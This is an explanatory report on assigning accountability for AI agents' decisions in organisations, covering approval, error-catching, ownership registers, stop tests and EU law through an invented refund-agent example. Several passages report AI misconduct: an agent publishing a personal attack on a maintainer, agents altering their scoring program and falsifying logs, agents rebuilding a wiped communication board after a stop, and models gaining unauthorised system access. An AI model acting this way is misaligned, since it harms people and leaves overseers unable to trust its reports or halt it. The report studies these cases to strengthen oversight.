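# Accountability for AI-driven decisions in organisations: who approves, who catches errors and who bears the consequences

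## What accountability means when software takes the action

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Organisations have long arranged this among their staff. A manager approves a payment, an auditor queries it, and a manager who approved it carelessly may lose a bonus or a job. This arrangement is harder to run when an AI agent makes the payment. An AI agent is an AI system that not only produces text but also acts through other software, such as payment systems, code repositories and email. It can issue a refund, change the code behind a live website or end a patient's insurance cover before any employee has looked at the case.

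An invented retailer uses an AI agent to read each refund request, check the order and either pay or refuse. The agent settles 2,000 requests a day, averaging 40 pounds each and totalling 80,000 pounds. If it runs around the clock, it makes a decision every 43 seconds. It settles 3 per cent of requests wrongly, so 60 times a day it either pays an invalid claim or refuses a valid one. If these claims are of average size, they total 2,400 pounds a day, or roughly 876,000 pounds a year. Most requests are small, with 25 per cent (500 a day) above 50 pounds and 5 per cent (100 a day) above 100 pounds.

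### An actor, a forum and the possibility of consequences

Much of the recent work on AI accountability starts from a definition Mark Bovens developed to assess whether the institutions of the European Union were accountable. He needed a test narrower than "good governance", so *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor, a parliament or a professional body. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

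Scholars disagreed about whether the last element belongs in the definition, since some thought that reporting and debate were enough. Bovens kept it because the possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them, separates accountability from merely supplying information. He preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because forums also reward, and because an ombudsman with no formal power to punish can still secure redress. His list includes fines, disciplinary measures, a ruined reputation and the forum's power to veto a decision. Publishing information is not enough for accountability, because nobody in particular has to scrutinise it. A dashboard of refund decisions would also be insufficient if no one had the job of questioning them.

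Software can fill part of the actor's role. The refund agent can log which order it read, which rule it applied and how much it paid, and it can generate an explanation on request. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating an AI system as a "proxy actor" in this limited sense. Auditors can examine its stated reasons as an account, with no claim that the system is a legal person or morally to blame. The paper's own experiments suggest caution. Variants of three small models were trained on norm-following and norm-breaking examples and tested on moral dilemmas, and the paper reports a systematic divergence between the action a model selected and the reasons it gave. It argues that a forum judges the explanation an actor offers, regardless of the internal process behind it. That argument is more convincing for people than for software, because a forum can punish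 a manager for a false account. At the retailer, a log of the payment is better evidence than the agent's explanation of why it paid.

Software cannot fill the last part, facing a sanction, because an agent has no pay to lose, no licence for a regulator to withdraw and no liberty. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) holds that there is no accountability without a sanction, so the forum should question the party responsible for the system. It adds that the process ought to end in an update to the system, since the purpose is better conduct in future, and allows that an update may sometimes count as part of the sanction. Even so, correcting the refund agent is closer to repairing a till than to disciplining a cashier, and somebody must have a reason to order the repair.

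### Terms that everyday speech runs together

| Term | Meaning | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A duty that falls to someone, or the credit or blame for how that person carried it out | An engineer has the job of setting the agent's spending limit correctly |
| Accountability | The duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it, judge it and attach consequences | The head of customer service explains a month of wrong refunds to a director who can cut her bonus |
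| Answerability | The explaining part of accountability alone, without consequences | A clerk tells a customer why the refund failed, and nothing further happens to the clerk |
| Liability | The legal duty to compensate someone or accept a penalty | The company owes a customer the 40 pounds it wrongly withheld |
| Decision right | The recognised authority to make, approve or stop a given kind of decision | A team leader may overturn a refusal |

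One person can hold some of these without the others, and the most damaging combination is accountability without the matching decision right. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), which looks at how workers' needs change with the role an AI system plays, found that organisations often introduced a system for productivity and left the worker's role to emerge afterwards. Workers could then have to explain or carry out the system's outputs without the authority or support to do so well. The clerk in the table is in this position if she can read out the agent's refusal but cannot reverse it.

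### From advice to action

Until recently, most AI systems in offices only made recommendations. If a system recommended refusing a refund, a clerk who saw the customer's photograph of a broken kettle could pay it anyway. When software takes the action itself, the money may have left the account before anyone can intervene. Some errors are easy to correct, such as a wrongly refused refund, which can be paid later if the customer complains. Others, such as a lapse in medical cover during an illness, may do harm before they are corrected. A veto, one of the consequences Bovens lists, is useful only before the decision is carried out.

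In February 2026, an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source system that people run on their own computers, submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. After a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. According to *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026), this happened too fast for any human overseer to intervene, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person operating the agent. The agent posted an apology, but giving this account of itself did not change its behaviour, and it went straight on submitting code to other projects.

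Having a person check the output before it takes effect does not guarantee that errors will be caught either. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. A clerk with this bias may confirm a wrongful refusal without opening the order, even though the photograph is one click away.

### The responsibility gap

It may seem unfair to blame anyone when an agent acts in a way nobody foresaw and before anyone can stop it. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) is the standard statement of this argument. It holds that people can fairly be blamed only if they had control over what happened and knew the relevant facts. An ordinary machine comes with an operating manual that specifies how it will behave, which transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. The operator is then responsible for the result if the machine behaves as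 specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. But a machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules by which it acts, so no manual can specify its behaviour in advance.

Matthias's example is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which loses a good deal of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. He rejected the option of having a human expert check every output, because if an expert were available for every case, nobody would need the machine. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the same worry about AI agents, whose rapid spread could produce a great deal of economic activity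 for which no entity is responsible.

The main reply is that people chose to deploy the system, configured it and permitted it to act. Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), builds a version of this reply on an old philosophical case, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to treat the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, and the parents may demand that he answer for his part. On Kiener's account, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. When an autonomous lorry hits a pedestrian, the candidates include software engineers, testers, compliance officers and users, so the difficulty is that many people are answerable. Kiener offers his account as the best explanation of what we think the driver owes, not as a conclusive argument.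 *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and calls the gap a mirage. It argues that a system that can bear no responsibility cannot take any away from people, so designers answer for their design choices and operators for verifying the output.

These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Matthias is concerned with blame and liability for a particular act that nobody could predict, and Kiener with the duty to explain, which survives even when blame does not. For an organisation, the reply seems the better guide in most cases. Proper testing could have shown the retailer that about 3 requests in 100 would go wrong, even though nobody could have predicted that the agent would refuse one particular kettle. Someone connected it to the payment system either knowing that error rate or without finding it out. Matthias allows for this kind of responsibility in a footnote,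 where he accepts that the elevator's maker might be responsible for selling it without adequate warning. He also dismisses human checking on the assumption that a person must check everything or nothing, but the retailer can have staff check only some requests. The responsibility gap remains a problem to some extent when an agent does something that no reasonable test would have revealed. The people who deployed it still owe an explanation, but it is much less clear that anyone deserves blame.

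### Accountability sinks and the problem of many hands

When many people are answerable for a decision, in practice it can be much as if no one were. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Policies pass through so many people that an organisation's conduct results from "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". He describes four ways for a forum to choose whom to hold to account: the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to what he or she did. He thinks the individual approach is the most morally adequate, but it also depends most on knowing who did what.

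Dan Davies, in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), uses the term "accountability sink" for a system that delegates decisions to a rule book or a set of standard procedures, so that no one can identify the source of a mistake. The *New Statesman*'s review of the book, *The end of accountability* (2024), retells one of his examples. In 1999 the Dutch airline KLM found that 440 pet squirrels had travelled on a flight without the right paperwork, and airport staff destroyed them. *Accountability sinks*, an essay from the 250bpm newsletter, quotes Davies's observation that the only safeguard was a vague hope that the workers would disobey a sufficiently grotesque instruction. He thinks it unrealistic to expect someone to follow orders 99 times and then act independently on the hundredth. An employee who confirms an AI agent's decisions all day, nearly all of them correct, is in much the same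 situation.

On Davies's account, a sink prevents the feedback of the person affected by a decision from reaching the system that made it. *Accountability sinks*, on the website A Working Library, gives the example of a hotel company that cuts its cleaning staff. A guest whose room is not ready can complain to the clerk, who can offer a voucher, but the complaint never reaches the executive who made the cut. The retailer would create such a sink, perhaps without meaning to, if customers could contest a refusal only by writing to the agent that had refused them.

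### When accountability cannot be achieved

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues argue that some conditions make accountability impossible, however hard people try. They reviewed 15 papers, re-analysed 27 interviews with AI professionals, and identified 20 such conditions in nine categories, each with a diagnostic question. The conditions include responsibility spread over many teams, models whose outputs nobody can trace to a cause, software that outpaces its overseers, and licence terms that push blame onto users. Another is "nominal responsibility", where a person is formally responsible but lacks the authority to intervene. When the researchers applied the questions to OpenClaw, they found 17 of the 20 conditions. They describe OpenClaw as the most autonomous publicly documented system, and concede that choosing it may partly explain the high count.

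The researchers also say that effort is futile only while the arrangement stays as it is. They place the conditions that make it futile on a scale, according to how far reform can change them. At one end is the machine's inability to experience punishment or remorse. No reform can alter that, so an organisation can only assign liability to people regardless of fault or restrict where it uses the system. At the other end is the spread of responsibility within a single organisation, which clear allocation and good tracking may fix. Much of what could go wrong at the retailer is towards that end.

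The allocation has to come early. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) would have people decide and document, before deployment, what harms are foreseeable, who has authority and who owes what to whom. It would also have them rehearse their response to an incident. For the retailer this work comes down to three questions:

- Who approves? Someone gave the agent the power to pay, and someone has to decide which payments should wait for a person's consent.
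- Who catches errors? There are 60 wrong settlements among today's 2,000, and the customers who received money they had no claim to are unlikely to write in.
- Who bears the consequences? Once the money has gone, or a customer has gone without it, someone has to explain, someone has to pay, and the agent can lose nothing.

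## Finding who decides now and naming an owner

An employee at a large American retailer used AI to automate customer emails, and a mistake in the instructions sent false refund and cancellation notices to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* retells this anecdote from an executive at Teramind, which sells software for monitoring employees. It also reports a Wharton School survey that asked more than 1,000 business leaders who should answer for a consequential AI error. About a quarter chose the employee using the system, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. Around 10 per cent blamed the vendor and about as many were unsure. Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the survey, says in Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?* that when he put the question to senior executives,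 the most common reply was that they had never thought about it.

In the case of the emails, there is a reason to hold each party accountable. The employee wrote the instructions, the manager may have asked for the automation, the risk team may never have looked at it, and the vendor supplied the system. Choosing between them requires knowing who could have changed the outcome.

### Tracing one decision

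It is best to trace a decision backwards, from its effect to the request behind it, because a payment or a letter leaves a record that few people will dispute. Suppose the refund agent refuses to refund a kettle that stopped working on its twentieth day, because it has applied a 14-day limit that the retailer meant only for unwanted goods. The person tracing the decision works back from the refusal to the customer's request and notes who shaped the decision at each point.

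| Part of the decision | At the retailer | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The operations director asked for refunds within the hour | Project approval and budget |
| Configuring the limits | An engineer entered the 14-day limit without the exception for faulty goods | Change history of the agent's rules |
| Connecting the system | The IT team gave the agent access to orders, payments and customer email | Access records |
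| Reviewing the case | Nobody did, and the refusal went straight to the customer | The agent's log, and the record of who opened the order |
| Explaining the result | A clerk read out the refusal on the telephone | Call notes |

The clerk is the only employee the customer meets, but she had no part in the decision. The engineer made the mistake, though he could also have correctly copied the limit from someone else's badly written policy. The agent is not on the trace's list of people, which keeps attention on those who can help prevent the same problem next time.

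Job titles are a poor guide when filling in such a table. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, suggest looking at three kinds of evidence: formal rules, such as policies and approval matrices; technical controls, such as permissions to deploy or roll back software; and what people do in practice, including who has rejected or reversed something. They suggest recording any conflict between these and treating the authority to approve as unsettled until somebody resolves it.

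The row for review needs the most careful checking. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) describes two accounts that institutions give when an automated decision goes wrong. In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements, and lost. In a case that a federal judge allowed to proceed in June 2026, Workday, whose software screens job applicants, argues the opposite, that its customers' staff make the hiring decisions. Montgomery points out that a log will record an approval as a human decision without recording whether approval was the only practical choice. A trace should therefore include what the reviewer could see, how long she had and whether she could say no.

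### What workers answer for

Three field studies have examined how people end up responsible when an AI system takes over part of a decision. *From Tool to Agent*, the most detailed on this point, draws on workplace interviews of about 90 minutes each with 16 American workers, who also demonstrated the systems they used. Six were doctors, five worked in banking, and five worked with systems that scheduled staff, supported hiring or marketing decisions, or allocated resources. For each system, the researchers asked who issued the decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences when it failed.

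The doctors used AI as an assistant. It flagged possible bleeds on a scan or suggested a diagnosis, and they made the decision and answered for it. They wanted help with checking, for example a warning that the quality of a scan made the output less reliable. In the banks the system was an arbiter. Automated underwriting approved or denied a loan, and staff answered to the customer for a decision they had not made and often could not explain. One loan officer had two clients in very similar circumstances. The system approved one and denied the other, and he could only tell the second that he didn't know why. Other officers saw bankruptcies that followed a natural disaster or trouble with medical insurance, but had little means of entering such facts into the system.

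In the remaining group, the system filled the role of a manager, because its output became the expected course of action and workers answered mainly for departing from it. A recruiting director said that once the AI recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." He kept the formal right to decide, but he had to explain himself only when he overruled the system. This is easy to miss in a trace, because on paper his job looks much like a doctor's.

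Each arrangement appeared in only one line of work, so the study cannot separate the arrangement's effect from that of, say, a medical licence. The sample of sixteen people is also small. The categories are still useful for the retailer, whose clerk is clearly in the same position as the bank staff.

Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes a longer study of what people in that position do next. From 2019 to 2025, researchers followed a large German bank where an AI system decided loan applications and loan officers could not override it. The system gave the officers a few bullet points for each rejection. These sometimes made no sense to them, such as an "unstable financial situation" for a customer with a steady income and no open loans. Many officers were reluctant to admit this to customers who expected an expert. They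 instead gave reasons from older banking practice, such as a weak credit history or stricter income thresholds, even where these had nothing to do with the system's rules. Customers noticed that the reasons did not fit their finances, and some moved to a competitor.

This is worse for accountability than the American loan officer's "I don't know", because the customer received an invented explanation of the decision. Nobody at the bank would have learned from such conversations that the system's reasons were poor.

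The same researchers found better results elsewhere. From 2018 to 2022, they studied recruiters at a global consumer goods company who used a tool to predict candidates' suitability. The recruiters improved the tool's results as they answered hiring managers' questions and criticisms. At a biotechnology company, between 2021 and 2023, a machine sorted seeds by quality, and seed experts learned which interpretations helped supply-chain managers make better decisions. The Harvard Business Review article attributes the difference to the recruiters and seed experts dealing with the same colleagues repeatedly, while disappointed borrowers left. That is plausible, though the three companies differed in many other ways, and colleagues are more forgiving than people who have just been refused a mortgage. The article recommends involving staff in developing and evaluating the models, and rewarding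 them for questioning decisions that look hard to justify.

Thuis, Li and van Heck (2023), in *Who Takes Responsibility for AI?*, found that responsibility for decisions made with AI varied even within one large organisation. In their qualitative field study, it was sometimes shared, sometimes centred on the data scientists and sometimes centred on the experts in the business. They attribute the differences to how the AI system had changed people's tasks and what each group then needed to have explained. A company that wants to know who decides now will have to trace a case for each of its AI systems, because the answer for one is weak evidence about another.

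### Responsibility charts

Once the trace shows who decides, the usual next step is a responsibility chart, often called a RACI chart after the initials of its four roles. For each activity, the chart lists who is responsible for doing the work, who is accountable for the result, whom to consult beforehand and whom to inform afterwards. For "change the refund rules", the retailer might list the engineer as responsible, the head of customer service as accountable, the finance department as consulted and the clerks as informed. By convention each activity has only one accountable person, so the organisation has to argue over who that should be, which many would otherwise avoid.

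Engel and Duske (2025) developed a chart of this kind for AI in *AI Governance in Large-Scale Organizations*, drawing on earlier literature and interviews with nine AI governance leaders at multinational companies. The chart centralises accountability with top executives and spreads the responsible roles among AI specialists further down. The interviews support the chart as a description of what experienced people consider sensible, but they cannot show whether companies that follow it make fewer mistakes.

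One problem with entering an AI agent in a responsibility chart, for example as the party that settles refund requests, is that it treats software as a member of staff. An experiment suggests that doing so changes how people behave. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers framed the AI as an employee, managers identified 18 per cent fewer errors. The accountability they placed on individuals fell by 9 percentage points, while the accountability they placed on the AI rose by 8.

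Emma Wiles of Boston University led the study with researchers from Boston Consulting Group, and their paper followed in July 2026. According to SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026), the managers saw identical output under both labels. The article reports small differences across the full sample, a weaker result than the first headlines gave, and a clearer 16 per cent drop in monitoring at firms that already treated AI as an employee. So the label alone may do little harm in a company that regards agents as software, but where a company has given them names and job titles, the chart should at least list a person in every cell.

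A chart also doesn't show whether anyone can overrule the person it lists as accountable. Wang and Liu make this point about role matrices in general and about approval rules in software, where several required reviewers may all answer to the same boss. One row can also cover several different decisions. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, an agent that handles invoices may settle a small discrepancy within the finance team's tolerance, but a change to a supplier's bank details needs separate verification outside the agent's control. A single entry for "process invoices" would assign both decisions to the same person on the same terms.

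### The responsibility anchor

Wang and Liu's remedy is a narrower role that they call a responsibility anchor, a person or formal organisational role with the authority to accept or reject residual risk. Residual risk is what remains after the tests, limits and checks. At the retailer, it includes the 60 requests that the agent settles wrongly each day. Somebody must have the authority to decide whether the company will accept those errors or the agent must wait. An administrator doesn't gain this authority by having the password that switches on the payment connection, and a compliance officer may have it without any access to the system.

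The definition allows for one anchor or several. An organisation has a single centre if one person can finally accept or reject the risk, and can override everyone else without changing the rules of governance. It has multiple anchors if at least two people hold rights of acceptance that neither can normally take from the other. Wang and Liu write the condition for a change x as

Accept(x) = Accept₁(x) ∧ Accept₂(x) ∧ … ∧ Acceptₙ(x),

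where the numbers stand for the anchors whose consent that particular change requires. The symbol ∧ means "and", so one refusal or one missing answer is enough to hold the change back. With a single centre the right-hand side shrinks to one term.

Their worked example is an online order system with a status called "cancelled". The status covers orders whose customers changed their minds and orders that closed because payment never arrived, and the company wants to give the second kind its own status, "expired". Coding agents can quickly make that change across the whole system. But a payment might arrive after the order has expired, and what should happen then concerns both the people responsible for orders and those responsible for payments. If each has an independent anchor, both must accept the change.

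Suppose a change needs agreement from the anchors for orders and payments, and only the orders anchor has agreed. If payments has a legitimate anchor who hasn't answered, the change is pending and somebody should follow up with her. If nobody legitimately holds the payments role, the change isn't ready for acceptance, and management has to appoint someone first. Both cases look the same on a project tracker, as finished work that has stalled.

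Adding agents does not change who the anchors are. A founder who goes from one coding agent to twenty is still the only anchor, though she now has far more to accept. Two engineers working alone can form an organisation with more than one anchor if each has the final word over part of the system. Wang and Liu present the framework as theory that still needs field testing, and large companies may well have informal vetoes that fit it badly. It is still useful to ask of each person on an organisation chart whether they could refuse and whether the refusal would stand.

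### A register of running agents

The anchor accepts a risk on a particular day, but the agent then runs for months. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a one-time instruction that keeps running. It stores the instruction but not its purpose, and it carries on after the person who wrote the instruction has moved to another job. They cite a 2026 survey, which they call rough because a seller of control tools commissioned it. In the survey, 82 per cent of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved, and only a fifth had a set procedure for shutting down old ones.

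The paper proposes a register that gives every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. As with a sunset clause in legislation, the agent stops on that date unless someone renews it. The paper compares this arrangement to a power of attorney, which gives someone else control in writing, within limits, and can be revoked. The record of what the agent did must come from the system monitoring it, never from the agent. The paper cites recent evaluations at OpenAI in which agents altered the program that was scoring them and falsified their own activity logs.

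The one-line purpose is the least obvious field and may be the most useful. If the refund agent's purpose is to pay valid claims quickly, its owner can see that offering customers store credit to drop a claim falls outside that purpose. If she had only the agent's instructions, she might think the offer was an efficient way to close requests.

If an agent's owner leaves, its expiry date may be too far off to help. An owner might leave in April when the agent expires the following March, so it runs for eleven months in the name of someone who no longer works there. The register therefore needs a named successor who has accepted the role in advance, and a rule for what happens if the successor declines. It also needs a link to the personnel department's list of leavers, because otherwise the person most likely to notice the outdated entry is the owner who has just left.

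### A person, a date, a number and a stop

Almost any organisation can say that it takes oversight of AI seriously. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test meant to exclude answers that a communications team could write. To the question of who can say no, an acceptable reply must contain:

- an identifiable person with defined authority, since a committee, a function or a job title is not enough;
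- the date on which the arrangement came into force, or will;
- a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions people challenged, how many changed as a result, or how long checking took;
- a stop that someone has used, or tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that neither has happened.

"Our AI council oversees all refund decisions" fails every part of the test. This statement passes, although it sounds less reassuring: "Since 1 October 2026 Priya Shah has been able to suspend the refund agent; staff have challenged nine of its rules and she has changed four; we have not yet tested a full stop." A high number of stops does not count as a good score in this test, because frequent stops can mean watchful supervision or sloppy work earlier on. The number of decisions changed after a challenge carries more weight. People Managing People's *Who Gets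 to Disagree With the Model?* similarly asks companies that have named someone accountable for one example of that person overruling a decision influenced by AI.

If the name is to mean much, the owner should be senior, and someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going ahead should challenge it beforehand. An owner who overrides a warning should give written reasons. Any later review should judge the decision on the evidence available at the time, so that a reasonable choice can be defended even if it turns out badly. The paper accepts that such a record provides only answerability, and says "the name is decoration" if the record can lead to no correction or sanction.

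The paper first addresses AI laboratories, which decide whether to train or release a model. Their published rules meet some parts of the test better than others. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the chief executive, or someone he designates, the final decision on release, including whether to accept the residual risk, and allows the board to reverse that decision. The framework provides an identifiable decision-maker and a date, but no count of decisions that anyone challenged or changed.

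People outside the laboratories are in a weaker position. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving third-party evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and OpenAI agreed to do the same. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that these evaluators will be able to look and warn, but know of no laboratory that has described who outside the company can stop anything. Microsoft AI's draft code of conduct forbids its models to resist correction or shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues approve of this rule and ask who has the power to correct the models or shut them down.

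Some laboratories have published numbers, mostly about incidents. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and reported three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. This disclosure is useful, but outsiders cannot learn from it whether anybody's objection ever changed a decision.

A stop that someone has used may still not hold. At OpenAI, staff rebuilt a service that agents had been misusing and wiped the message board the agents used to communicate. Within days of the evaluations restarting, the agents had built a new board. This is a reason to record the result of a stop test as well as its date.

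Rosenbacke and colleagues ask each laboratory to begin by publishing a governance map of who holds each power and who can override it, and argue that this would give competitors very little. They based their proposals on a comparison of fifty older mechanisms, such as football referees and bank supervisors, and concede that the theory they cite does not establish that the measures will work. The test also measures disclosure, so a laboratory that keeps its sound arrangements private would fail, while a badly run one that publishes candidly could pass. It may still be the best test available to a customer or regulator who can see only what is public.

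### One owner or several

Many practitioners favour a single owner. "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running," Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make told ITPro. She added that the owner must be able to change or suspend the workflow. Wiles also says that a person should own every agent, in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

The survey evidence for this view mostly shows confusion. Asana, which sells work-management software, surveyed 2,025 knowledge workers in Britain and the United States in 2025, and a third did not know whom to contact when an AI problem arose. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* pairs this with a finding from Wharton's survey of the same year that a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI. Wharton ran that survey with the consultancy GBK Collective, and Knowledge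 at Wharton reports that it covered more than 800 senior leaders at American companies with over 1,000 employees. The two figures measure different things, because workers may not have heard of their company's chief AI officer, or may know whom to contact even if it doesn't have one.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* takes the other side, arguing that the search for a single culprit fails once AI systems make organisational decisions. It proposes "narrative responsibility", in which people reconstruct how a failure really happened and distribute ownership across teams. The trace of the kettle gives this view some support, since at least three people contributed to the refusal. The variety of failures also supports it, since few managers understand every kind. IT Brew's *Who’s accountable when there’s an AI disaster?* (2025) reports a survey by the software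 marketplace G2 in which 82 per cent of 1,035 decision-makers had experienced an incident with agentic AI. The incidents ranged from invented facts to leaked data and compliance breaches. Nathan Olson of the advisory firm Baker Tilly recommends a collaborative model in which the company works out each way a system can fail and who is accountable for each.

A named owner who cannot suspend the agent also risks being blamed for decisions she had no power to stop. Montgomery cites Madeleine Clare Elish's term for someone an organisation puts in this position to absorb the blame, a "moral crumple zone".

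The two sides disagree less on the details. Olson's model still makes somebody accountable for each failure, and in ITPro's article a named owner is essential but risk and operations teams can share the monitoring. Donna Wilczek of the invoicing company Basware suggests a workable division in the same article, in which the executive who approves an agent's role is responsible for that design and an employee who reviews one exception is responsible for the decision she is actually able to make. The remaining dispute is over who prevails when functions disagree, for instance when the security team wants to turn off the refund agent and customer service wants to keep it running through the January returns.

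Requiring joint consent to start or change an agent is slow, but it keeps any one department from imposing its risks on another. Requiring joint consent to stop an agent would be perverse, because the errors would continue while the departments conferred. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that before a rocket launch, each station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. The sensible arrangement for most companies is probably one owner who answers for the agent as a whole, separate anchors for the few areas where another department carries real risk, and several people who can halt the agent. That judgement rests on argument, because the surveys count people who do not know who is in charge, and none compares error rates under one owner with error rates under several.

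Who the owner is matters as much as how many owners there are. Data scientists understand the model, but they usually cannot decide whether a lower error rate is worth slower refunds. The head of the business process is a better choice, provided someone technical has given her a way to suspend the agent herself. Outside suppliers are poor candidates. Jerry Caviston, chief executive of the data company Archive360, told ITPro that a provider may share responsibility for a defect, but that the organisation deploying an agent must own how it uses the agent.

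### What the law requires

European law will soon make part of this compulsory. Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, organisations that use a high-risk AI system in their work must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. They must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. High-risk uses include shortlisting job applicants and assessing individuals' creditworthiness, but not handling ordinary refunds.

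These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A company could satisfy Article 26 with several overseers instead of a single owner, but the requirement that they have "authority" is demanding. Loan officers who cannot override a decision, like those at the German bank, could hardly serve as its overseers, so such a bank would have to appoint people who can override decisions.

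Britain has stricter rules about individuals, though only in financial services. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, regulators approve the people who hold senior management functions in a firm, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The senior manager for lending would ordinarily be responsible for an AI agent that approves loans. Whoever is responsible for the firm's technology may share that responsibility, and the firm has to be clear which of them answers for what. Most retailers are outside the regime, but they could still borrow the statement of responsibilities, a short document that a person signs before anything has gone wrong.

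### The refund agent's entry

The retailer chooses Priya Shah, its head of customer service, as the owner. The operations director wanted the agent but does not run refunds, and the engineer who configured it cannot decide how many errors customers should put up with. The finance director becomes a separate anchor because refunds are paid from her account.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Priya Shah, head of customer service, from 1 October 2026 |
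| Purpose | Pay valid refund requests quickly and tell other customers clearly why we have refused |
| Permissions | Read orders and requests; repay the original card up to the price paid; email the customer. No access to its own rules or log |
| Payments that wait for a person | As the approval rules specify |
| Residual risk | Up to 3 per cent of requests settled wrongly, about 60 a day. Shah and the finance director both accepted this on 1 October 2026 |
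| Monthly numbers | Refusals that staff or customers challenged; decisions changed as a result; rules changed |
| Who can stop it | Shah, her deputy or the team leader on duty, by withdrawing its access to payments. Not yet tested |
| Record of actions | Kept by the payment system and the monitoring team |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, when it stops unless Shah and the finance director renew it |
| If the owner leaves | Tom Reid, her deputy, takes over on her last day if he accepts in writing. Otherwise the agent loses its access to payments that evening |

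Two lines in the table are uncomfortable to write, the one admitting that nobody has tested the stop and the one accepting 60 errors a day. Shah may prefer to leave out the error figure, but the company is accepting those errors whether or not she writes them down, and the finance director might have asked for a lower rate if she had seen the figure earlier.

If the agent stops when it expires on 31 March, 2,000 requests a day will go back to the staff. At five minutes each, that is about 167 hours of work a day, enough for 21 clerks on eight-hour shifts. A company that has moved those clerks to other jobs will renew the agent whatever its record. Well before March, Shah has to arrange for the staff or get the directors to agree to slower refunds.

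## Choosing which actions need approval and who gives it

The last blank line in the refund agent's register entry is for payments that wait for a person. Priya Shah, the agent's owner, has to choose which actions are worth a person's attention, because an approval gate (a point at which an action waits until a person or an automated check allows it) takes up staff time, and people who answer many requests in a row stop reading them closely. She could still make every payment wait, and a director who has just read of 60 wrong settlements a day might prefer that.

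### Sorting actions into classes

The best way to start is to sort actions by whether they can be undone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, 158 of them with confirmed harm. Among the reports that showed whether the user could recover, the loss was permanent in 40 per cent and easy to repair in only 31 per cent. Some harm is irreversible by nature, such as leaking a password to an attacker.

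A company can design other actions to be reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject it in the other 3. The retailer could hold its refunds until the evening so that staff have a few hours to cancel a bad one, but the operations director asked for refunds within the hour.

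The size of the possible loss also matters, including losses to people outside the company. If an agent wrongly ends a patient's insurance cover, the patient may lose far more than the insurer does. The number of people affected matters too, since one faulty instruction can reach thousands of customers in an afternoon. ITWeb, a technology news site, warns that an agent issuing many small refunds can create a substantial loss, which a limit on each payment would not prevent.

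Once Shah knows these things about an action, she can put it in one of five classes.

| Class | Suited to | Example in software work |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | Small, frequent actions that are easy to undo | Edit a file whose earlier versions are saved |
| Act and report | Actions that somebody can still reverse after reading the report | Restart a test server and tell its owner |
| Wait for one approver | Larger losses, or harm to people outside the team | Release a change to the live website |
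| Wait for two approvers | Large and permanent losses, or risks to another department | Delete old customer records |
| Never act | Actions this agent has no good reason to take, or that would defeat its controls | Turn off its own log |

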